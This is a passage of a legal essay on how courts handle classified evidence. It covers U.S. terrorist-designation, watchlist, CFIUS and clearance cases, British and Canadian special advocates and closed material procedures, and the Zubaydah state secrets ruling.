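In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the Council relied on *State Farm* to argue that the department had to explain why it now treated the Council as an alias after declining to do so in 1997. As far as the Council could tell, the only new evidence was an FBI agent's second-hand account of fundraising. Judge David Sentelle replied that the court could "neither confirm nor deny" this. The judges had read the whole record, including the classified part, and found enough to support the designation. The Council had made the kind of specific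 objection that *State Farm* allows, but it never learned whether it was right about the evidence.

The groups did better on due process. The government argued that foreign organisations had no constitutional rights, but the Council had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed an interest in a small bank account. The People's Mojahedin had made little attempt to show its own presence in the United States, but Sentelle held that it could rely on the Council's because the department insisted that the two were the same organisation.

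Sentelle used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process the groups should get. A court weighs the private interest against the government's interest, and considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce mistakes and how much an extra safeguard would help. Sentelle thought national security justified withholding the classified evidence, but saw no reason for it to stop the department from warning a group that had already been on the list for two years. He required the department to give notice of a coming designation, hand over the unclassified evidence and let the group answer in writing. The department could delay these steps until after the designation only if it showed a specific need to. He left the existing designations in force in the meantime.

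The department followed these steps and kept both groups on the list, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision on the People's Mojahedin in 2003. A year later the court upheld the decision on the Council in a second *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*. Judge John Roberts, now chief justice, wrote that the unclassified evidence was sufficient "by a comfortable margin". FBI agents had searched a house in Virginia and found the two groups' papers mixed together, along with a chart that described the Council as the movement's political branch. In 2004 the court also applied Sentelle's rule to a licensing dispute, holding that pilots whom the government considered security risks had no right to see the classified evidence against them.

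Because the public evidence was enough, Roberts did not have to decide the harder question of whether an agency can win when its case depends on evidence that the other side has never seen. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that its terrorist designation cases had not settled it.

By then the group was trying to get off the list. It pointed out that it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003, and that Britain had removed it from its own list. The department refused in January 2009 and only then gave the group a heavily redacted summary of its reasons. The department declassified more material during the lawsuit, some of it on the day the group's opening brief was due. The new material included a claim that the group had trained women for suicide attacks in Karbala.

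The government argued that the delay had done no harm because the most important part of its case was classified and the group would never have seen it. The judges disagreed because a convincing answer to the public evidence might have changed the secretary's view of the secret evidence too. They were also unsure which reports the secretary had believed. One report about a possible attack in Baghdad carried a warning that the original sources were unknown. The court sent the decision back and told the department to identify the sources it relied on and the part of the statute to which each piece of evidence related.

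Judge Karen Henderson wrote separately that the classified evidence was enough on its own, and that earlier decisions allowed the court to rely on it. But she agreed to send the case back because she was not confident that the secretary had based the decision on that evidence. Her reasoning essentially applied the rule in *Chenery* to a record that only the judges and the government could read. The department took the group off the list in September 2012, shortly before a deadline the same court had set.

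### Wind farms in Oregon

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, all in or near airspace where the Navy trained. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials who review foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. In September President Obama ordered the company to sell the projects. Neither he nor the committee told Ralls what the danger was. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

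Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The law firm Wiley Rein explained at the time that the judges distinguished between the president's final action and a constitutional claim about the steps leading up to it. The court held that Ralls should have had notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, as in the Mojahedin cases.

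That November the committee gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*, an article on vLex. Judging by that number, a case the government treats as secret may rest on a great deal of unclassified material. But Ralls could use the pages only to try to change the government's mind, because no court could overturn the president's decision on the merits. The two sides settled in 2015.

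### A summary or a cleared lawyer

In February 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of a charity, the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, and seven months later designated it as a supporter of terrorism. Before the designation, the Treasury had given the charity some documents and asked for a copy of a Koran, but had not explained what it was investigating. The charity guessed correctly that the Treasury was interested in a $150,000 cheque meant for Chechens, but incorrectly that the Treasury objected to its distribution of Korans. The Treasury did not give its full reasons until 2008.

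In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Treasury could use classified evidence without disclosing it, but held that the Treasury also had to take reasonable steps to make the process fairer. It could, for example, have given the charity an unclassified summary, or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. The court acknowledged that these steps would not always be possible, because sometimes even the subject of the evidence is secret.

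The Treasury argued that it had designated too many people to provide a summary to each of them. It did not argue that a summary would endanger security. The judges replied that very few designated people responded, and that many were foreigners with no constitutional right to a summary. The Treasury had already produced a three-page summary for another charity, KindHearts, after a judge in Ohio ordered the government to declassify or summarise its evidence, and to let a cleared lawyer see it if that did not work.

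The Oregon charity stayed on the list. The judges had read the classified record and were confident that a summary and proper notice would not have changed the Treasury's decision, so they treated the violations as harmless. They rejected one of the Treasury's three reasons, that a man named Al-Aqil controlled the charity, because he had left its board almost a year before the Treasury froze its money. According to the Charity & Security Network, an association of non-profit groups, the government decided in June 2012 not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

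The D.C. Circuit had refused to treat a similar violation as harmless in 2010, and its approach seems safer. Judges who have heard only from the government are poorly placed to decide whether the charity could have added anything. The Ninth Circuit did have good reason to find the violation harmless on its particular facts. Another designated man sat on the charity's board, and the charity had kept him there even after learning of the Treasury's concern, which a summary could not have changed. But if the decisive evidence had been secret, the judges would have had to guess how the charity would have replied if allowed to.

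### Watchlists

For years, Americans turned away by airlines could not find out whether they were on the No Fly List. In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown of the federal district court in Oregon ruled for thirteen of them, holding that the government's complaints procedure violated due process because it did not tell them whether they were on the list or why. The following year the government began disclosing their status to citizens and permanent residents who asked, and giving those on the list an unclassified summary of the reasons where it considered one possible. The Ninth Circuit upheld the new procedure in 2019, even though the government could still withhold some of its reasons and evidence.

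The government doesn't do this for the much larger terrorist watchlist, which can lead to extra searches at airports and borders. Five people who believed they were on it sued, arguing among other things that the government had acted arbitrarily. In *Kovac v. Wray* (2022), Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal district court in Dallas, had to decide how much of the administrative record they could see.

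The plaintiffs did not object to Starr alone reading the classified part, but they wanted to see the material that was sensitive but unclassified, including the government's manual for deciding whom to list. The news site *The Intercept* had published what appeared to be this manual in 2014. Starr read the secret record and refused to release any of it, even to the plaintiffs' lawyers on condition that they keep it from their clients. He treated the manual as still secret because the government had never confirmed that the leaked copy was genuine.

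The plaintiffs also suspected that the record was incomplete, because it did not explain how officials had arrived at their standards for listing people. The government replied that documents explaining this were deliberative and so did not belong in the record. Starr accepted this, along with an official's sworn statement that the record contained the procedures in force at the relevant times. He ordered the government to supplement the record within 45 days, but only with any withheld material related to the plaintiffs' claim about procedure. This in effect let the government decide whether it had anything to add. The following year he ruled in the government's favour.

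Courts often leave deliberative documents out of the record in ordinary cases too. But in the census case, the challengers found evidence elsewhere that the commerce secretary's stated reason was contrived. The people suing over the watchlist had few ways to find such evidence. And Starr read a secret record selected by the agency whose decision he was reviewing.

### TikTok's secret filings

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. TikTok challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit under the First Amendment. The government defended it partly with classified evidence, which it asked the judges to read without showing TikTok. TikTok wanted the court to refuse the evidence or appoint a special master to deal with it.

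TikTok was challenging an act of Congress, not an agency decision, so *Chenery* did not apply. The law also had no provision like section 1327 authorising secret evidence. On 6 December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law on the public filings alone, so it did not have to decide whether it could consider the secret ones. The Supreme Court also upheld the law, unanimously, on 17 January 2025. It stated in a footnote that it had not considered the classified evidence, but did not explain why.

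Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately. He welcomed the footnote and wrote that efforts to bring secret evidence into court raise "obvious constitutional concerns". He cited *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his security clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements by people he could not question. Under *Greene*, the government must normally disclose its evidence so that the person concerned can show that it is untrue. Gorsuch left open whether classified evidence could be handled fairly in some cases, but he thought the Court should not consider it in this one.

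A company facing a secret record can quote Gorsuch, but he wrote only for himself, and a court could distinguish TikTok's case from one in which Congress has expressly allowed secret evidence. The outcome is probably more useful to the government, which won without the classified filings. The government had publicly admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but the judges accepted its predictions about what China could do. If courts are this willing to trust the government's public account of a threat, the government may rarely need secret evidence.

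### How often the government loses

Nobody appears to have counted how often courts rule against the government after reading a secret record. A count would be difficult because some rulings are sealed and judges often say that the public evidence was enough. The Mojahedin litigation gives a small sample. Between 1999 and 2010 the D.C. Circuit ruled five times on challenges by the two Iranian groups, siding with the government three times and sending the decision back twice on procedural grounds. It never found the evidence insufficient or removed a group from the list.

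The standard of review explains some of this. In the terrorist designation cases, judges ask only whether the secretary "on the face of things, had enough information" to reach the conclusion, not whether the information is true. They have also refused to review the secretary's finding that a group threatens national security, which they regard as a political question.

Courts have occasionally found secret evidence inadequate. In a case decided by the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the government had used classified evidence to try to exclude several long-time residents from the country as a security threat. The trial judge read the evidence and ruled for the residents. It concerned a foreign organisation to which they nominally belonged, and did not show that they had done anything dangerous themselves. The Ninth Circuit upheld his ruling and called such use of secret evidence presumptively unconstitutional.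 In *Al Haramain*, in 2012, it doubted whether that presumption was still good law, and held that in any case the fight against terrorism was exceptional enough to overcome it.

In 2008 the D.C. Circuit overturned a military tribunal's finding that Huzaifa Parhat, a Uighur held at Guantánamo Bay, was an enemy combatant. The classified reports against him did not name sources for their most important claims, so the judges could not assess them. The government argued that the claims were reliable because several documents repeated them. Judge Merrick Garland rejected that argument, citing Lewis Carroll's Bellman, who insists that whatever he says three times is true. Parhat's lawyers had clearances and had read much of the classified record, so the case is better evidence for the value of cleared lawyers than for that of judges reading alone.

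In both cases the weakness was visible in the documents themselves. A careful judge can notice that a file contains nothing about the person it is supposed to incriminate, or that its sources are anonymous. She can also compare the evidence with the agency's stated reasons, as the Ninth Circuit did when it rejected the claim about Al-Aqil. Such review is a real check and may encourage officials to prepare their files more carefully, although nobody outside the government can tell how much.

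A judge reading secret records in chambers is much less likely to notice a plain factual mistake. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was on her way to a flight in January 2005 when police in San Francisco arrested her because her name was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes, but a judge reading it in chambers would have seen a properly completed form. The agent learned of his error only in 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, and the following year a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

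## Cleared lawyers, special advocates and summaries of secret evidence

Secret evidence rarely gets the kind of questioning that exposed the mistake in Ibrahim's case, because the people with the most reason to challenge it cannot see it. The usual remedies are to give them a summary or to let a security-cleared lawyer see the evidence on their behalf.

### Graymail and criminal trials

In the 1970s American prosecutors sometimes dropped charges against spies and officials who threatened to reveal secrets in court, a tactic known as graymail. Before the trial, a prosecutor could not know which secrets the judge would let the defendant mention. Congress dealt with this in the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which makes the judge decide in advance:

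1. Prosecutors who owe the defence classified documents can ask the judge to let them delete passages, or to replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. They can make this request to the judge alone.
2. The defendant must tell the prosecutors which secrets he expects to reveal.
3. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed to the public, and decides which of those secrets are relevant and admissible.
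4. The prosecutors can then offer a substitute. The judge accepts it only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If no substitute is good enough, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the indictment, though she may instead drop some of the charges or decide a disputed issue against the government.

At the fifth step the government faces the choice that Maris wanted to give it in *Reynolds*. It faced that choice in the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's former station chief in Costa Rica, for lying to investigators about secret arms supplies to Nicaraguan rebels. Fernandez wanted to use classified details of the agency's work in Central America to show that he had told the truth. In 1989 the judge found the government's substitutes for those details inadequate, Attorney General Dick Thornburgh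 refused to release the details, and the judge dismissed the case.

Defence lawyers generally need clearances to read the classified material, and their clients often never see it. But prosecutors can't use evidence at trial if the defendant's lawyer has seen it and the defendant hasn't. A jury convicted Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, an American student, of joining an al-Qaeda cell in Saudi Arabia, based partly on classified messages. His cleared lawyer had read them in full, while Abu Ali saw an edited copy. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit held that this violated his right to confront the evidence against him, but it upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong. That right applies only in criminal cases, so a company or charity challenging an agency can't rely on it.

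The Act is weakest at its first step, where the judge has to work out what would help the defence without hearing from it. Many judges let defence lawyers explain their strategy in private beforehand, so that the judge knows what to look for. A judge in a civil case is free to do the same, and Lamberth's short-lived order in *Horn v. Huddle* went further.

### Contract disputes on a secret record

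A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can challenge the award by filing a bid protest in the Court of Federal Claims. The judge applies the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the agency's administrative record, as in other challenges to agency decisions. If the contract is classified, much of the record may be too, but the company's lawyers can usually read it if they have the right clearances.

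In *Leonie Industries, LLC v. United States* (2016), the entire record was classified as Secret. Leonie had lost an Army contract to a rival, SOS International, which joined the case to defend the award. All three sides wrote classified briefs, and a Justice Department security officer passed them between the lawyers and the court. Chief Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith heard classified argument on 13 April 2016 and ruled against Leonie the same day. She gave her full reasons that December in an opinion that is also classified. The public received an order of about a page, with no description of the contract's purpose or the errors Leonie alleged.

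Nobody outside the case can tell whether she was right. But lawyers with a strong incentive to find a flaw in the Army's reasoning had read the record. That did not happen in the D.C. Circuit's terrorist designation cases.

Cleared lawyers are hard to get. *Key Considerations for Litigating Classified Bid Protests* (Mullen, Nandivada and colleagues, 2023) advises companies to hire them long before the agency awards the contract. Protests must be filed within days, but an agency can take months to admit a lawyer to one of its most sensitive programmes. Even at a large firm, few lawyers know this kind of work, and far fewer of them have clearances. Outside experts on technology or costs need clearances too.

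The agency also makes the final decisions on security. It can insist on classified procedures partway through a case, so a company whose lawyers lack clearances has to look for other lawyers. Lawyers may have to write their briefs at a government site during its opening hours. They can tell their clients very little about what they read, because even in an unclassified protest a court order bars them from sharing a competitor's confidential information.

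Companies sometimes win. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, also hears bid protests, although it can only recommend a remedy. In October 2021, it upheld Microsoft's protest against the National Security Agency's award of a cloud computing contract to Amazon (GAO 2021). GAO found parts of the agency's evaluation unreasonable and recommended that the agency evaluate the proposals again. The redacted decision, published later, shows that GAO rejected Microsoft's complaint about how the agency had scored the companies' management plans. The agency repeated the evaluation and chose Amazon again in 2022.

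Cleared lawyers are easier to use in bid protests because the agency has already trusted the competing companies with secrets, and much of what the lawyers read concerns a project their clients know well. An agency has much more reason to deny a company's lawyers access if it excluded the company because of intelligence about the company itself.

### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist living in England, spent more than six years in detention while the British government tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. He could put his case to a panel of three advisers, but he had no lawyer there and received only an outline of the allegations. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not a proper judicial check on his detention. The court pointed to Canada, where it understood that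 a security-cleared lawyer could stand in for a person excluded from a hearing.

Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence, and the role of special advocate. The attorney general, a member of the government, appoints an independent barrister with a security clearance as the advocate. She can talk freely with the excluded person until she reads the secret material. After that she needs the court's permission to discuss the case with him, and the government can object. In the closed hearings she argues that some of the material is safe to disclose and challenges the rest, if necessary by questioning government witnesses.

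Special advocates soon found they needed help from the people they represented. In 2009 Britain's highest court considered the cases of several terrorism suspects living under strict curfews. Following a European ruling from earlier that year, it held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call a summary of this kind a gist. If the government considered even a gist too dangerous to disclose, it could not rely on the allegation. The government dropped some of the restrictions rather than disclose more.

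British judges haven't extended this right to everyone. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested some of his relatives. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused him a gist because his liberty was not at stake. A company that loses a licence would probably be in the same position. The Ninth Circuit was more generous to the charity in *Al Haramain*.

Meanwhile, Canada had been letting judges review secret evidence alone in some deportation cases. Ministers could issue a security certificate declaring a foreigner a danger, detain him, and defend the decision in his absence. Adil Charkaoui, a Moroccan living in Montreal, challenged this procedure, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously for him in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that judges could not make up for the missing party because they had no means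 of investigating the facts themselves. She cited British special advocates as one of several fairer arrangements, and Canada's Parliament adopted a version in 2008.

That year ministers issued new certificates against five men, including Charkaoui. Courts eventually upheld two and quashed three. In Charkaoui's case the government withdrew some of its evidence rather than disclose it, and admitted that the rest was not enough to support the certificate. In the case of Mohamed Harkat, whose certificate was upheld, it emerged that the intelligence service had not told the court about an informant's failed lie detector test.

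Special advocates were not the only reason for these results. In a second *Charkaoui* ruling, in 2008, the Supreme Court had required the intelligence service to keep its original notes and give the judge its whole file, not just the parts ministers relied on. An American supplier challenging its exclusion under section 1327 has no such guarantee.

### Closed material procedures

British courts did not at first have these procedures in ordinary civil lawsuits. When former Guantánamo detainees sued the government for complicity in their mistreatment, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that judges could not hear secret evidence against them without Parliament's permission. The government asked for that permission. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses, was unpersuaded in its report *Legislative Scrutiny* that many civil cases needed secret evidence, but Parliament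 gave permission in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

Under the Act, a judge first decides whether to allow a closed material procedure, as these hearings are called. She must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. She then decides which documents the government can withhold, and considers requiring a summary. If the government won't disclose a document she has refused to let it withhold, she can stop it from relying on the document or make it concede a point. The trial judge may write a public judgment and a second one that the excluded party never reads.

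The government made five applications for closed material procedures in the first year, according to BBC News' *How many times did court doors close?*. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year to June 2025, when government bodies made 12 applications and another party made one. Judges that year allowed closed procedures in response to 16 applications, some of them from earlier years, and revoked none. They issued five closed judgments and six open ones on the substance of cases.

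These figures leave out immigration appeals and several other kinds of closed hearing, which have their own rules. They also can't show how often judges refuse applications, because many wait years for a decision.

Many of the cases come from Northern Ireland, where people have sued over crimes they blame on state informers. Claimants can also apply for a closed procedure. In 2021 the lawyer for two people suing over weapons smuggled to loyalist paramilitaries asked for one, and the court granted it the same day. A claimant may prefer this to losing the evidence altogether, as happened to El-Masri.

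A few of the cases resemble American challenges to agencies. Ministers ordered the investment company LetterOne to sell a British broadband business because of LetterOne's Russian shareholders, and the company challenged the order. The government applied for a closed procedure in April 2023, and in February 2024 the judge ruled on what it could withhold. In November 2024 she rejected the challenge in an open judgment and a closed one. The company had appealed by the time of the Ministry's count.

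The Campaign Against Arms Trade had more success challenging arms exports to Saudi Arabia. It lost in 2017, but in 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for it because ministers had never tried to assess whether past Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. American judges are supposed to look for this sort of gap under *State Farm*, and the campaigners could argue about it in open court without knowing what the secret reports contained. Ministers then made the assessment, resumed the exports in 2020 and defeated a second challenge in 2023.

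Closed cases can take years. Two people suing the Northern Ireland police for wrongful arrest faced an application for a closed procedure in January 2016. The judge dismissed their claims in a closed judgment in April 2025 and published an open one four weeks later.

### The Ouseley review

Parliament had asked for a review of the Act as soon as practicable after June 2018. The government did not appoint the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley as reviewer until February 2021. He finished that December, and the Ministry published his *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) almost a year later. It covers the Act's first five years.

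One of Ouseley's 20 recommendations was to publish details of individual cases, so the latest annual report lists the parties and dates. Special advocates were particularly unhappy about the lack of staff and other support. In April 2024, 25 of them told the attorney general that they would take no new appointments until the government fixed the system's defects, according to the Law Gazette, a legal newspaper.

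The government replied to Ouseley the following month and accepted 16 of his recommendations. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024), a leading special advocate, called the response underwhelming and noted that it came nearly six years after the date Parliament had set for the review to begin. The boycott shows an awkward arrangement in which courts need special advocates to make secret hearings look fair, but the advocates depend on the government for their appointments, vetting and support staff.

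### Advisers to the surveillance court

The United States has a narrower version of this in its surveillance court. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has considered government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists, normally hearing only from the government. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the court had secretly approved the collection of most Americans' phone records, Congress gave it outside advisers in the USA Freedom Act of 2015.

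The court must keep a list of at least five cleared people who can serve as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate, and it may appoint one in other cases. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to appoint to the court's yearly review of the main programme for monitoring foreigners abroad, but limited the amici in that review to issues the court identifies.

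An adviser has no client to take instructions from, because the target of the surveillance doesn't know about the case, so the adviser argues for privacy and civil liberties in general. This can work well on questions of law. In 2018 the advisers argued that the FBI was breaking a new law that required it to record when it searched a database of intercepted messages for Americans' communications. Judge James Boasberg agreed, and a higher court upheld his ruling the following year.

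The advisers play no part in most individual applications, where the important questions are factual. Criminal defendants can challenge the surveillance later, but courts have almost always decided these challenges without showing the application to the defence. In 2014 a trial judge in Chicago ordered the government to show an application to defence lawyers who had clearances. The federal appeals court reversed her order because a lawyer needs both a clearance and a reason to see a secret, and the judges thought they could check the application themselves.

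### Can an advocate answer facts without instructions?

The main objection to the role of special advocate comes from special advocates themselves. In 2011 more than fifty of them told the British government that closed procedures were inherently unfair and did not work effectively. Once they had read the secret evidence, they could not ask the excluded person about it without the court's permission. They seldom asked for permission, partly because the request would show the government what they were thinking. They also had no practical way to call their own witnesses, and much of the evidence was second-hand. JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, also told Ouseley that the procedure was inherently unfair.

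Suppose the secret evidence is a report that a man met a terrorist in Birmingham on a particular afternoon. He may have been at a hospital in Leeds at the time. His advocate can question the source's reliability, but she will not know to check the hospital unless he mentioned it before she read the report. The same might happen to a company accused of sending a chip to a forbidden buyer, even if its engineers could have explained that the serial number belongs to a different product.

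Something like this happened in the surveillance court between October 2016 and June 2017, when the FBI obtained four orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. One was that Page had for years been an approved contact of the CIA and had told it about some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source". Page could easily have corrected this, but a special advocate who couldn't speak to him would have had to think of requesting the CIA's files and then find the relationship there.

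Judges have nonetheless defended special advocates by pointing to cases the advocates have won. In 2004 a Libyan known as M, whom the British government had detained without trial as a terrorism suspect, was freed because the evidence did not justify the suspicion. Lord Woolf, the most senior judge in England, accepted that the procedure was "not ideal" but thought the case showed that special advocates could secure justice for a detainee. Two years later, a special advocate who happened to act in two cases noticed that the government had given the court inconsistent accounts of the same false passport.

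These successes mostly involved flaws visible in the government's own material, like those American judges found in the cases of Parhat and Al-Aqil. An advocate is still more likely than a judge to find them, because she argues for one side and has more time to read. The passport example also depended on luck, since another advocate would have seen only half the contradiction.

Some judges have been less impressed. In the 2011 case about the Guantánamo detainees, Lord Kerr rejected the idea that a judge who sees everything must be better placed to reach a fair result. He wrote that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." This is a reason to prefer a gist where one is possible. The man in Leeds can answer an allegation that includes a date and a city without learning who reported him. But sometimes the date itself would identify the informant, and then a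 special advocate is about the best a court can offer without revealing the secret.

The objection is therefore convincing for facts that only the excluded party knows, but much weaker for legal errors, missing analysis and contradictions in the file. Agency review involves both kinds of problem. If a company's own lawyer had a clearance, he would often do better than a special advocate, because he knows the company's business and can keep asking it general questions. He too would have to avoid revealing what he had read.

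### Who decides which lawyers can look

American courts cannot simply order an agency to clear a company's lawyer, because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval base for nuclear submarines because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to a board that reviews the dismissal of federal employees, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The Court wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance," and it thought that outsiders without the necessary expertise could not sensibly second-guess a prediction about whether someone might leak secrets.

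*Egan* was about a labourer and an administrative board, but judges have since applied its reasoning to courts, and in practice this gives agencies a veto over their opponents' lawyers. Even a lawyer with a clearance can see a secret only if an official agrees that the lawyer needs to know it. In 2009, in a suit over warrantless surveillance, the government found two lawyers suitable for clearances, then refused to show them the key document because, it said, they didn't need to know what it contained.

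Courts can still put pressure on an agency that won't show evidence to a cleared lawyer. A judge might exclude the evidence or decide the issue against the agency, much as judges can under the Classified Information Procedures Act. But for secret records, Congress has often done the opposite and told judges to read the evidence alone.

Disputes over lawyers' clearances escalated in 2025, when President Trump issued orders against several law firms because of their clients and causes and directed officials to suspend the clearances of the firms' employees. Four firms sued. By June, as Judge Loren AliKhan noted in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court that had considered one of the orders had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked it.

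Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than two decades. In 2019 he advised the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump called him a "sleazeball". In March 2025 Trump told agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others. Zaid then could not access a secret whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file, and had to turn new clients away.

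In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali avoided *Egan*'s limits on judicial review by relying on a distinction the D.C. Circuit had drawn in 1993, under which courts cannot review an agency's judgment of a particular person but can review the methods it uses. The government admitted that no agency had assessed Zaid individually, and Trump's memorandum did not mention national security. Ali found that Zaid's security clearance was revoked only because he had worked for clients opposed to the government. On 23 December he temporarily barred the government from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid, ruling that it probably violated his rights to free speech and due process.

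He also found a probable violation of the clients' right to choose their own lawyer, which the Constitution protects to some extent even in civil cases. This finding could help a company whose lawyer loses a clearance during a dispute with an agency, but it would not give a clearance to a lawyer who never had one.

The government can get around Ali's ruling by opening an ordinary investigation of a lawyer it dislikes and revoking the lawyer's clearance for individual reasons. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to review even constitutional objections to the substance of such a decision, in a case brought by an FBI agent who had lost his clearance after polygraph tests.

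The government appealed in January 2026. It wants a much broader rule than the one in *Egan*, where the Supreme Court assumed that the board could still check whether the Navy had followed its procedures. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit at the hearing on 14 May that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. If the judges accept this, a president could revoke the clearances of an agency's most effective critics at any time while it was defending a secret record.

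The same three judges heard the law firms' cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that one of them, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to decide the dispute over clearances. The article forecast a ruling within weeks. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, still listed the suit as ongoing, with a docket last updated in July 2026.

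## Zubaydah, Fazaga and the use of the privilege since 2022

Cleared lawyers and special advocates can help only while the secret evidence remains in the case, and the government claims the state secrets privilege to have that evidence removed. The Supreme Court had hardly examined the *Reynolds* test since 1953, but in March 2022 it decided two cases about the privilege on consecutive days.

### A prison in Poland

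American and Pakistani forces captured Abu Zubaydah in Pakistan in March 2002. The CIA believed he was a senior al-Qaeda leader and waterboarded him more than 80 times. Two CIA contractors, the psychologists James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, had helped design the agency's interrogation methods. Zubaydah has been at Guantánamo Bay since 2006.

In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that the CIA had held Zubaydah in Poland from December 2002 to September 2003. Polish prosecutors reopened an investigation into whether Polish officials had been complicit, but the United States refused to share evidence. Zubaydah's lawyers then turned to a statute that lets federal courts order witnesses to give evidence for use abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine*, they wanted to question Mitchell and Jessen for the prosecutors in Kraków.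 They also asked for thirteen categories of documents about the prison and his treatment there.

The government claimed the privilege over anything that would confirm or deny that Poland had hosted a prison. Neither country had officially admitted it, although Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks Gitmo detainee's search for testimony about CIA torture* (2022) notes that a Senate report referred to "Detention Site Blue" more than 60 times. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2019 that something so widely known could not be a secret, and that Mitchell and Jessen, as private citizens, could not confirm anything on the government's behalf.

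In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court reversed this decision. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that confirmation by an insider can do harm that press reports cannot. Foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA because they trust it to keep the relationship secret, and they might cooperate less if it broke its word, even about something journalists had already reported. Mitchell and Jessen had worked so closely with the agency that their testimony would amount to confirmation by the CIA. Because Zubaydah wanted evidence for a Polish investigation, almost any answer would tend to confirm or deny that the prison was in Poland, as Howe explains in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*.

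Breyer also thought that Zubaydah had little need to establish the location, which counted in the government's favour under *Reynolds*. Zubaydah's lawyers had told the Court that they mainly wanted to know what had happened to him there.

The argument about trust is plausible, and it explains how a fact can be both well known and privileged. But it would apply to nearly any CIA operation with a foreign partner, however old. Its result here was also odd, because the Polish prosecutors were investigating their own country's officials and had asked for the information.

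### How the justices divided

Six justices voted to dismiss Zubaydah's request, but for different reasons. Clarence Thomas, joined by Samuel Alito, thought the judge should first consider the need for the evidence. If that need was doubtful, as he thought it was here, the government's formal claim should be enough and the judge should not assess the danger of disclosure any further. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined most of Breyer's opinion, and Kavanaugh wrote separately to stress that a judge ordinarily need not examine the evidence.

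Elena Kagan agreed with Breyer that the location was privileged but would have let the case continue. She thought Mitchell and Jessen could describe how the CIA had treated Zubaydah during the relevant months without saying where he was. Breyer answered that testimony given for these subpoenas would point to Poland anyway. He ruled only on the requests before him and did not rule out a different request.

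Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Sonia Sotomayor. He thought judges should not pretend not to know what they knew as citizens, and he suspected that the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment. More broadly, he argued that officials have reasons to classify too much and little reason to admit mistakes, so a judge who simply defers to them lets them judge their own case. He cited the unread accident report in *Reynolds* as a warning.

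Gorsuch wanted the government to give specific reasons for expecting harm and judges to test those reasons independently, reading the evidence in private where that would help. He also pointed to practical safeguards, such as the code names for places and people that Mitchell and Jessen had already used when testifying in other proceedings.

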